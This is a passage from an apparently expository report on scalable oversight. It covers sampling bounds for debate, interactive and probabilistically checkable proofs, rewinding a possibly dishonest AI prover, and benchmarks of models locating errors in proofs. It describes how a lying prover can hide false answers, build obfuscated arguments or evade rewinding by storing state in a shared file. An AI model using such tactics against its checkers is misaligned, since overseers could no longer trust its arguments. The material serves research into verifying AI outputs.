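To reach 99%, the judge needs 371 runs, the smallest k for which (80/81)^k is below 0.01. At one minute per leaf, that takes about six hours, compared with 109 for the whole tree. If Bob picked uniformly among all nine subclaims, his chance could be as low as (2/9)^4, or about 1 in 410, and the judge would need 1,887 runs.

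The sensitivity depends on how many subclaims Alice says are true:

| Rule at every split | Claimed true | Fewest that must be false | ρ | Least chance per run | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of nine must be true | 9 | 5 | 1.8 | 1 in 10.5 | 47 |
| Most of nine must be true | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 72 |
| Most of nine must be true | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 1 in 30 | 135 |
| Most of nine must be true | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 81 | 371 |
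| Most of nine must be true | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 625 | 2,876 |
| All nine must be true | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | 30,213 |

A dishonest Alice would like to claim a bare majority. If only four subclaims are true, she can claim that five are, which takes one lie. A limit of 3 rules this out by forcing her to claim at least six, which takes at least two lies.

In the last row, the judge would make more checks than there are leaves, because random draws repeat. Checking the whole tree once would take less work.

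The number of runs depends on ρ and the depth, and barely on the width. Suppose each claim rests on 99 published papers and Alice says that 66 of them support it. The majority is overturned only if at least 17 of the 66 fail, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. A tree with four such levels has 96 million leaves, but 1,044 runs are enough for a 99% chance of finding the flaw.

"All must be true" is fragile only when Alice says the claim is true. If she says it is false, she has to name a false subclaim, and Bob checks that subclaim directly. The sensitivity is then 1, and the first run exposes her if she is lying.

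### Why the bound holds

The proof follows one wrong answer down the tree. Suppose Alice answered the current claim wrongly, and let B be the set of subclaims she also answered wrongly. If we reverse her answers on B, all the subclaims are answered correctly, and the aggregation rule gives the correct answer for the claim. That is the opposite of Alice's answer, so B is a sensitive block.

By the constraints of the dual, the weights on B add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, or Alice would already have lost. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability

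Σ_{i in B} t_i / Σ_j t_j ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice is defending a wrong answer at the next level, and the same reasoning applies there. After d levels, with probability at least 1/ρ^d, she has either already lost or is defending a wrong answer at a leaf, where the judge's check catches it.

The proof holds whatever Alice knows, however much computing power she has, and even if she changes her argument between runs. Sensitivity can also differ between levels. Many conclusions need all of their main parts to hold, even if each part rests on plentiful evidence. If the rules allowed a sensitivity of 9 at the first split and 3 at the other three, the chance per run would be at least 1/(9 × 27), or 1 in 243. The judge would then need 1,117 runs to reach 99%, about three times as many as in the 371-run case.

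The proof assumes that the judge is always right. If the judge gets one leaf in a thousand wrong, an honest Alice has about a 31% chance of losing at least one of 371 runs, so the judge would have to tolerate a few losses. Over 1,000 runs, an honest Alice would lose about one on average and a dishonest Alice at least 13, a wide enough gap to set a threshold.

### No procedure that only asks questions can do much better

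Li and colleagues also prove that their procedure is close to the best possible. The tree in which Alice says that six of nine subclaims are true at every split shows why. The leaves that matter are the 6^4 = 1,296 reached only through subclaims she has called true.

Suppose someone hides errors in this tree at random. At the first split, they choose two of the six subclaims. Below each of those, they again choose two of six, and so on down to the leaves. This makes 16 leaves false, which is just enough to overturn the conclusion. Each of the 1,296 leaves has a probability of (1/3)^4, or 1/81, of being false.

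A judge who asks m questions about leaves picks a false one with probability at most m/81. If the judge misses every false leaf, all the answers are the same as they would be for a sound argument. Alice's messages can also be the same, in which case the judge cannot tell the two cases apart.

The theorem covers any tree in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. To give the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the argument is sound or flawed, a judge needs

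m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

questions. For a 1% chance of error, that is at least 80 questions in this tree and at least 6,430 in the tree where everything must be true. The procedure's 371 runs are within a factor of five of the first figure.

The bound applies even if the judge has an honest helper, Bob. Li and colleagues prove this by treating Bob and the judge as one checker who sees the whole tree in advance, chooses each question in light of earlier answers, and can talk to Alice as much as it likes. Bob is of little use because judgement is a black box. He can't know the answer at a leaf without asking, and his questions count too.

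This explains how other procedures can use so few checks. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the debaters already know all the answers. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks at most one question because the debaters have gone through every step. Somebody has to examine the leaves, and the bound limits how far anyone can reduce the total amount of checking.

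Earlier results about a single prover were similar. Aaronson reports a finding by Raz and others that a verifier who needs to read a certain number of entries can't reduce that number by questioning the prover over more rounds. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with one prover can handle every computation that consults a black box. If the computation's result depends on every answer from the box, the verifier has to check them all.

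The ρ^d in the bound comes from nesting one aggregation rule inside another. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) studied how such measures grow under this nesting in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*. The fractional measure multiplies from level to level under fairly general conditions. The older measure, which counts only whole blocks that don't overlap, does not always multiply. For one rule with six inputs, it is 4 at the first level but grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level in the long run. Earlier papers had wrongly assumed that this factor was 4.

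The theorem applies only when each leaf depends on a different question. If hundreds of leaves in the social scientist's argument all depend on whether one data file is authentic, a single answer settles them all. The theorem also assumes Alice's tree is fixed. She may be able to support the same claim with a sturdier argument, and then the judge needs fewer questions.

### How the guarantee compares with prover-estimator debate

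Both procedures accept the same class of arguments, those with low enough sensitivity at every split. But prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's reward only on average over a set of questions, while the sampling procedure guarantees the same minimum chance of catching her on every question.

Li and colleagues' Bob also uses the same procedure against every Alice, whereas the estimator has to adapt to each one. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that each does well by being honest whatever the other does.

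A Bob who follows a recipe also needs no training, so he would avoid the problem in Guan and Hou's experiment with small language models, where the estimator hardly improved. But the prover in their sample debate gave subclaims that had little to do with the claim, and no choice of weights can fix that. The aggregation rule has to reject such splits, or the judge will check leaves that don't matter.

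The training signal is still weak. In the tree with ρ = 3, an honest Alice wins every run, and a dishonest one may win 80 out of 81. This is far better than 6,560 out of 6,561, but a developer who trains on single runs would still reward nearly all of the lies. Prover-estimator debate also needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal.

### When the weights are hard to calculate

Bob's calculation can become difficult with many subclaims. With nine subclaims there are 511 possible blocks, and a computer can solve the linear program almost instantly. The number of blocks doubles with each additional subclaim, so with 99 subclaims there are more than 10^29, too many to list.

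Simple rules make the weights easier to calculate. Under an ordinary majority rule, only the number of subclaims that Alice calls true matters, so a short calculation gives the weights however many papers there are. Because the debaters choose the rule before they start, they could also calculate the weights for a narrow split in advance, since nine subclaims have only 512 possible patterns of answers.

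The papers may instead have unequal votes, perhaps because some studies are larger. Finding the exact sensitivity is then equivalent to a problem game theorists have studied for weighted voting, and it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. It becomes manageable if the votes are whole numbers of moderate size, and fast methods can get arbitrarily close to the exact answer. An approximate answer is good enough for Bob. If his weights satisfy every constraint and add up to 3.1 when the best possible total is 3, his chance at that split is at least 1/3.1.

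For an arbitrary rule, it is easier to show that a split is too sensitive than to show that it is sturdy enough. Bob can do the first by listing blocks whose weights add up to more than the limit. He never needs more than q blocks, and anyone can run the aggregation rule to confirm that each would overturn the conclusion. To show that a split is sturdy enough, someone must be certain that no block has a weight below 1. A dishonest Alice might therefore prefer a complicated rule whose weak points are hard to find. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple, which removes this option but also limits the kinds of argument an honest Alice can make.

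### True arguments that fail the test

Like prover-estimator debate, the procedure rejects true arguments that are too sensitive, including most mathematical proofs. It therefore doesn't answer Barnes's objection that honest arguments in the physics debates would still lose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical claims separately. The debaters would have to write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and would use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A formal proof of any length then becomes a single leaf, "Lean accepts this proof", which removes the fragile part of the tree. A person would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the argument needs it to mean.

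This division works if all important claims are either formal or well supported by overlapping evidence, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an optimistic hope. The claim "This code never deletes a customer's records" might be neither, because every path through the code matters and there may be no precise written definition of a customer's record.

### Using structure in the judge's answers

The lower bound assumes that answers at different leaves are unrelated. If they follow a pattern, one check can be evidence about many leaves.

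Chen and colleagues prove this for an extreme case, in which the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, two different parabolas at most twice, and in general two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at no more than D points. So a prover's polynomial that is wrong at even one point must be wrong at almost every point.

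The prover first finds one polynomial that gives all the questions put to the oracle during the computation and another that gives all the answers. It then commits to both cryptographically, so that it can't change them later, and proves that the computation reaches its result if these answers are right. The verifier picks a random point, asks the prover for the values of both polynomials there, and puts that one question to the oracle. If even one of the original answers was wrong, the oracle's answer will almost certainly differ from the prover's. With 6,561 questions, an oracle of degree 10 and 2^128 possible points, the chance of missing the error is about 1 in 10^33. The guarantee holds only against provers who can't break the cryptography.

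One query is enough here even if the result depends on every answer, as in the "all must be true" tree. (Chen and colleagues also have a method for computations that tolerate a small share of wrong answers, which leaves the oracle unrestricted.)

A random point usually lies between the real questions and doesn't correspond to any of them, but the oracle still has to answer it. A database can serve as the oracle because there is a standard way to extend any table of yes-or-no entries to a low-degree polynomial, but a person can't say what lies between "is this sample large enough?" and "does this line remove duplicate records?"

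Li and colleagues think it implausible that methods like this will carry over to people, because they would require something like reading the code behind human judgement. A model trained to predict people's answers does have code that a verifier could use, but a proof about that model would establish only what the model predicts. Chen and colleagues see their result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, and they leave open whether a single-prover proof exists for such oracles. Human answers may well have some learnable structure, which no current procedure uses. For example, a person who rejects one survey for its small sample will probably reject similar surveys too.

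## Rewriting the argument so that a few checks suffice

In the procedures so far, the prover gives an ordinary argument and someone decides which step to check. The judge can instead demand an argument in a form where this decision hardly matters, either because a computer can check every step or because the prover has to encode the argument so that an error shows up almost wherever the judge looks.

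### A proof that a program checks in full

Lean checks a proof with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel checks every step, so nobody has to choose which to check.

In November 2026, mathematicians used this to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the AI model Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released only a four-page note and the Lean code, not a paper. The code has 17 million lines, which would take 97 years to read at one line a minute for eight hours every day.

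One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The communities had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
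3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's version.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's kernel accepted the exported proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Computers did nearly all of this. People had to judge only whether the few lines of the formal statement are right. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader also has to trust the definitions it relies on, including that of the zeta function.

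Few judges will have a statement that experts have examined so carefully. Suppose the social scientist's AI agent proves in Lean that its clean-up program works, and the formal statement is that the output contains no duplicate records. A program that deletes every record would also satisfy that statement.

Lean also can't determine whether a sample is large enough. The agent could write such judgements into the proof as assumptions, and Lean would confirm that the study's conclusion follows from them. But if all 6,561 leaves are human judgements, the judge still has 6,561 assumptions to check.

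### Making an error spread

Some computations leave records too long even for the judge's computer to read. If the judge checks a few random positions in an ordinary record, they will probably miss a single error, but the prover can encode the record so that any change to it alters nearly every position of the encoded version.

The encoding uses polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + x + 5. A polynomial's degree is the highest power of x in it. Suppose a record consists of the three numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a dishonest prover changes the last one to 4. We find the lowest-degree polynomial that passes through each set of three numbers, and use it to continue the list:

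| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True record, from x + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| False record, from 1 + x(x + 1)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 22 |

To get a fixed number of positions, we do the arithmetic on a clock with 101 hours, where 0 follows 100. Each list then has 101 positions, and the two lists agree only at positions 0 and 1. Comparing them at one random position reveals the difference 99 times in 101, compared with one time in three for the original records.

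The same holds for longer records. A polynomial through 6,561 answers has degree at most 6,560, so two different ones agree at no more than 6,560 positions. In arithmetic modulo 2^61 − 1, the chance that two different polynomials agree at a randomly chosen position is therefore at most about 1 in 350 trillion.

The judge doesn't have the true list to compare with, though. Interactive proofs and probabilistically checkable proofs get around this in different ways.

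### Catching a false total without finding the mistake

Suppose the prover claims that the formula "x or y" is true for all four combinations of true and false. It is true for only three of them.

The judge first turns the formula into a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and the prover's claim is that the four values add up to 4. (Similarly, "x and y" becomes xy.) The polynomial also has values when x and y are other numbers, and the judge uses these to test the prover, again on the 101-hour clock:

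1. The judge asks for the total over both values of y, as a function of x. The correct function is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2, for a total of 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The judge confirms that 1 + 3 = 4 and picks a random x, say 40. The prover's function gives 81 there, and the correct one gives 41.
3. The judge asks for the values at x = 40 as a function of y. The correct function is 40 − 39y. To reach 81, the prover sends 40 + y, which gives 40 and 41.
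4. The judge confirms that 40 + 41 = 81 and picks a random y, say 7. The prover's function gives 47. The judge then computes x + y − xy directly, which is 40 + 7 − 280 = −233, or 70 on the clock. The values differ, so the judge rejects the claim.

Each false answer commits the prover to another one, until the judge can compute the value without help. The prover escapes only if the judge happens to pick a point where a false line crosses the correct one. Two different lines cross at most once, so over both rounds the chance is at most 2 in 101. (Longer formulas give curves that can cross more often, so the judge uses a larger clock.)

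With 200 variables, there would be 2^200 combinations, but the exchange would take only 200 rounds, and the judge would evaluate the formula once. Nobody has to look for the combination that the prover got wrong. An extended version of this method lets a single untrusted prover establish anything in PSPACE, the same class of problems that debate can handle with two provers.

For purely mathematical questions, this solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find the false subclaim. But an honest prover has to add up the values over all the combinations, and no feasible prover could do this for every possible factor of RSA-2048. Chen and colleagues therefore build on interactive proofs for computations that the prover can carry out, in which proving the result takes only polynomial extra work.

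### Proofs that the judge reads in a few places

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes down the whole record without any conversation, using an encoding that spreads errors, and the judge reads it at a few random positions. By a theorem from the 1990s, a prover can rewrite any proof that a polynomial-time method can check so that the judge needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The judge still rejects a false claim at least half the time, and can make the chance of a mistake as small as desired by repeating the test.

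A dishonest prover might write down a table that isn't a proper encoding of anything. Suppose the table should contain the values of a straight line. The judge picks three evenly spaced positions at random and checks that the middle value is the average of the other two. A prover who alters one entry will usually pass this test but gains nothing, because the judge can recover the correct value from the remaining entries, which still determine the original line. To make the table closer to a different line than to the original, the prover would have to alter about half the entries, and the table would then often fail the test.

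### Why human judgement breaks the method

In the interactive proof, the judge had to work out "x or y" at x = 40 and y = 7. This is easy when the whole formula is written out. But if part of the formula is a person's judgement, no one can say what the person would answer at 40, since only 0 and 1 stand for real answers.

A result relativises if it still holds when all the parties can consult the same black box. The PSPACE result for debate relativises, because the debaters put only real questions to the judge, but the result for a single prover doesn't. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites a 1994 proof by Chang and others that, with a random black box, some PSPACE problems almost surely can't be verified using a single prover. In the same year, Fortnow constructed a black box that makes probabilistically checkable proofs fail.

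Encodings can show that the study's conclusion follows from the 6,561 answers the prover wrote down, but not that a person would give those answers. If the prover writes "yes" to a single question where a person would say "no", the encoding of the record can still be perfect, and the judge will notice the difference only by asking that question.

One might hope that some cleverer protocol avoids this, but Barbara and colleagues prove that none can do so in general. Their argument is easiest to follow for the tree in which all the leaves must be true. Imagine two situations:

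- A person would say "yes" to all 6,561 leaves. An honest prover convinces the judge that the conclusion is true.
- The person would say "no" to one randomly chosen leaf and "yes" to all the others, so the conclusion is false. A dishonest prover acts as if that answer were also "yes", and sends exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent.

The judge can tell the two situations apart only by asking about that one leaf. With 100 questions, the chance of asking about it is about 1.5%, no better than with 100 random checks of an ordinary argument.

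For some computations of t steps, no method works if the number of questions the judge asks grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the judge and prover can exchange many messages, the dishonest prover has limited computing power, and the judge can spend as much time as the original computation took. Debate avoids this limit because it assumes an honest opponent who already knows which answer is wrong.

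Barbara and colleagues prove a similar limit on the length of the argument. Suppose the claim is that some design would pass t separate black-box tests, and that describing a design takes t bits. The argument can't be much shorter than that description, even if the judge may ask many more than t questions. Roughly, there are too few short arguments to single out the right design from 2^t possibilities.

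Both proofs use a black box that gives random answers. People's answers are less random, and many conclusions don't depend on every answer, so the theorems don't rule out methods that make further assumptions.

### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. Early answers can affect later questions, so an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. For example, suppose the prover wrongly records a survey as monthly when a person would say it was weekly. The later questions are then about monthly data, and answers that are correct for monthly data don't count as errors.

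In the most efficient of their methods for robust computations:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question to the black box and every answer.
2. It sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. It proves, also by cryptography, that the conclusion follows from the recorded answers.
4. The judge picks about 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the black box.

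If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that all 2/ε checks miss them is at most e^−2, or about 14%, and more checks reduce it further.

Robustness depends on the true answers, which the judge doesn't know. If a paper needs the approval of most of nine reviewers and only four approve, a single false answer reverses the result, and the guarantee no longer applies. When all the questions are fixed in advance, the judge can avoid this problem by requiring a margin in the prover's claimed answers instead, as Li and colleagues do. If changing a share ε of the claimed answers would never change the result, a false conclusion still means that more than that share are wrong.

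Uniform checks are inefficient when some answers matter much more than others. Li and colleagues' weighted sampling looks compatible with this method, because the judge could use their weights to draw leaves from the prover's committed record.

Chen and colleagues' other method does not require robustness, but it assumes that the black box is itself a low-degree polynomial. The judge then needs only one question, as the previous section described. The prover may need many more questions than the original computation did, up to the original number multiplied by the polynomial's degree. If the original computation required 6,561 questions and the degree is 10, the prover may need up to about 65,600.

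*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* describes another way around the barrier, in which the black box signs each answer cryptographically, as a laboratory might sign its test results. The prover then shows that the conclusion follows from answers with valid signatures, so the judge doesn't have to ask the questions again. This works even if every answer matters. But the judge has to trust the signer, and the signer has to answer every question. In the running example, a person would still spend 109 hours judging leaves, so signatures save time only for those who check the argument afterwards.

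### Rewinding the prover

Cryptographic methods usually assume that the prover is an outside party with its own computer. But a company that checks an AI model can run the model on its own machines, save the model's state, and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to avoid the need for cryptography.

The prover again records all the questions and answers, together with the intermediate steps of the computation. It encodes the record so that errors spread, but keeps the encoding instead of sending it. The judge saves the prover's state, asks for the entry at one position, then restores that state before asking about another. Because the prover doesn't remember the earlier question, it can't adjust one answer to fit another, and its answers are as fixed as if it had written down the whole record in advance.

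Barnes and Christiano used a similar idea when they questioned a saved copy of a debater about what "the iceberg" meant, much as police question two suspects in separate rooms. Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding one prover gives the judge the same power as questioning several provers who can't communicate.

With a few such readings, the judge can check that the encoding is close to a proper one and that the claimed conclusion follows from the answers in it. The judge also recovers about 1.8/ε randomly chosen answers and checks them against the black box. A false conclusion passes all the tests at most one time in three, and further runs quickly reduce that chance. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. An honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the original computation.

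The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a shared file, for example, could record which positions the judge has asked about. The developer therefore has to isolate the model completely during the check.

Cryptography's security rests on unproved assumptions, and there is now a new reason to avoid it. Guan and colleagues point to October 2026 papers that report an AI-discovered refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are, and to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that relies on those papers. Rewinding can also be faster: when they adapted Flock, a cryptographic proof system for ordinary computations, to use rewinding instead, its prover ran about twice as fast.

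### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. As in an early debate experiment by Irving and colleagues, a small neural network classifies the digit from only six of the image's nonzero pixels. Its accuracy is 59.4% when the pixels are chosen at random. This network serves as the black box. Given six pixels and a candidate digit, it outputs whether that digit is its prediction.

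The computation queries the network on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and accepts the digit if most of the outputs are yes. The number of queries ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million). The judge had to keep the chance of accepting a false result below about one in a trillion.

| Questions in the full computation | Questions the judge asked (median) | Judge's time compared with the full computation |
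|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 4 times as long |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of questions the judge asked hardly increased with size because the computation was about equally robust at every size. Typically, around 31% of the answers could be wrong without changing the result. The chance that t random checks all miss an error is then at most 0.69^t, which drops below one in a trillion after about 75 checks.

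The judge's time is a less useful comparison, because the researchers had computed the network's answers beforehand and looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. If each question went to a large AI model or a person, the judge would start saving time on much smaller computations. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the full computation, and this ratio would also fall if each answer took longer to produce.

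The experiment shows that the arithmetic works at scale, but the task was very easy to check. A judge could have estimated the majority by asking about roughly 80 random sets of pixels, without any prover. The method is useful when there is a long calculation between the answers and the conclusion, or when later questions depend on earlier answers, and neither was true of this computation. Guan and colleagues also selected 50 images for which the result was already robust with 256 questions. The prover was a conventional program, and the reported runs tested only honest provers. The experiment also ignored the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although a large AI model would have to copy its state before every reading.

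### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate requires two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. If both come from the same training process, they may share a blind spot or cooperate against the judge. The methods of Chen, Guan and their colleagues need only one system, which may be dishonest, and nobody has to find a flaw. If an obfuscated argument contains many wrong answers, random checks expose it. If a few wrong answers are enough to support its false conclusion, the argument isn't robust and the judge shouldn't accept it.

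The argument about RSA-2048 is of the second kind, as are many honest arguments with long chains of necessary steps. These methods therefore fail on mostly the same arguments as prover-estimator debate and weighted sampling.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes but does little against a lying prover. Suppose nine people judge each of the 6,561 leaves, and all the leaves must pass. A prover can then hide one bad leaf by falsifying only five of the 59,049 answers. To have a 95% chance of finding a falsified answer, the judge needs about 26,600 checks, compared with 6,233 when one person judged each leaf. Redundancy helps the judge much more if the conclusion rests on several independent lines of evidence, so that a prover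 must lie about many different leaves. Chen and colleagues leave open how to express this in a general theory.

Extra answers also don't help when everyone makes the same mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies such errors as a weakness of debate. A single-prover method has the same weakness because it treats the black box's answers as correct.

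Finally, the judge needs an explicit description of the computation, including what to ask the black box and how to combine the answers. In Guan and colleagues' method, the judge's computer generally has to process the whole description once, though it can reuse the result for many inputs. Nobody has such a description for "write a sound paper about this survey". Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to apply their approach to tasks that people don't know how to do. The AI agent might write the description itself, as the prover in doubly-efficient debate may propose its own research plan. The judge would then need another way to check that the plan answers the question.

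## How well people and AI models locate a wrong step

An opponent who can point to the wrong step saves the judge nearly all of the work. To measure how well people and AI models can do this, experimenters give them a written argument and ask where it goes wrong. Most ask only for the first error, because it is unclear whether a later step that follows correctly from a false one should count as wrong.

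### From word sorting to Olympiad problems

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 step-by-step answers by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of simple puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. The answers averaged between 5 and 25 steps, depending on the puzzle. A model had to give the number of the first wrong step or indicate that there was none, and only an exact match counted.

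The best model, GPT-4, was right 53% of the time. People with no special training marked the errors for four of the five puzzles and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

PaLM 2 located at most 25% of the errors in its own answers. But when Tyen and colleagues told it which step was wrong and had it continue from there, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. When they picked the step at random, it corrected 5% to 22%.

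Newer models do much better on these puzzles. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 scored between 64% and 92% on the five puzzles, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. They also planted wrong steps in other models' reasoning on problems those models had already solved. The models usually detected the errors and recovered, often after a phrase like "wait" or "let me check", but recovering could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

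Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, moved the task to mathematics. They used 3,400 solutions by twelve AI models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad questions. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on correct solutions. This mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

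The solutions also show that a correct answer is weak evidence of correct steps. In the hardest group of problems, 52% of solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems.

This causes trouble for process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution. Many learn from automatic labels that count a step as right if it tends to lead to the correct final answer. The best existing process reward model scored 42.1 on ProcessBench, while Zheng and colleagues trained one on steps labelled by people that scored 56.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found that step-by-step annotations were particularly important for this test, and that a model trained on automatic labels did very badly.

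### Where models stand on harder proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at identifying the first wrong step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 2.5, compared with 58 on ProcessBench. Weak models failed because they called nearly every step correct.

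GPT-5 did better, with a score of 75.7, when it had to judge every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first step it rejected as its answer. The same judgements gave a score of 89.5 for whether a solution contained any error. So even in a solution of about nine steps, GPT-5 was better at detecting an error than at locating it.

A model can also reject a flawed argument for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of oversight have mostly measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, and seldom whether it identified the real problem. They built datasets in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban (an artificial language) that test the two separately. One part consists of arguments that give the right verdict on a computer program but misdescribe its flaw.

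*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same difference on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. The benchmark consists mainly of proofs on which an AI checker had given inconsistent verdicts, so it is harder than a random sample would be. Another AI model compared each explanation with the experts' notes and agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

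| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. If the explanation pointed to a sound step, a judge who checked that step would find no error and might then accept the flawed proof. These results date from July 2026, and the stronger models released since then probably do better.

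Research papers are longer and harder still. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. They ran a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, eight times on each paper and counted an error as found if any run reported its location. The model still missed roughly 40% of the errors.

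GPT-5.5 also checked 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. Here the model had to explain each error as well as locate it. It found 54% of the errors in a single run, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as separate blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checked every block assuming that the blocks it relied on were right.

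The rewriting makes a proof more like an argument tree, with each step set out so that a reader can judge it on its own. In one Olympiad solution, for example, an early result was that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The mistake is easy to miss when the two statements are far apart, but the rewritten block put them side by side.

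### Missed errors and invented errors

A critic can waste the judge's checks by missing a real error or by reporting one that doesn't exist. On Kong and colleagues' proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted more flawed proofs (251) but rejected fewer valid ones (17).

Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from being too strict, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Most of the errors it missed were unjustified or false steps, and most of the rest were gaps in the structure of the proof.

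False alarms matter more when flawed arguments are rare. Suppose a judge receives 1,000 proofs, 100 of them flawed, and makes one check whenever the critic objects. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would object to about 263 proofs and correctly identify the flaw in 55 of them, so about one check in five would find a fatal error. Claude Opus 4.8 would object to only about 70 and correctly identify the flaw in 35. A judge who can make very few checks would do better with Claude Opus 4.8, even though it misses more errors. If half of the proofs were flawed, 58% of the checks prompted by GPT-5.5 would find a fatal error.

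Running a critic several times, and rejecting a proof if any run reports a flaw, catches more errors, but each run is another chance for a false alarm. Tyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked models about each step separately, which made the models much worse at recognising answers with no mistake.

Extra runs help only if the critic misses different errors each time. In Barkallah and colleagues' test on research problems, GPT-5.5 found hardly any more errors in the original proofs with extra runs, but the share it found in the rewritten proofs rose from 66% to 71%. In a single run, about a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had found, whether or not the proofs had been rewritten.

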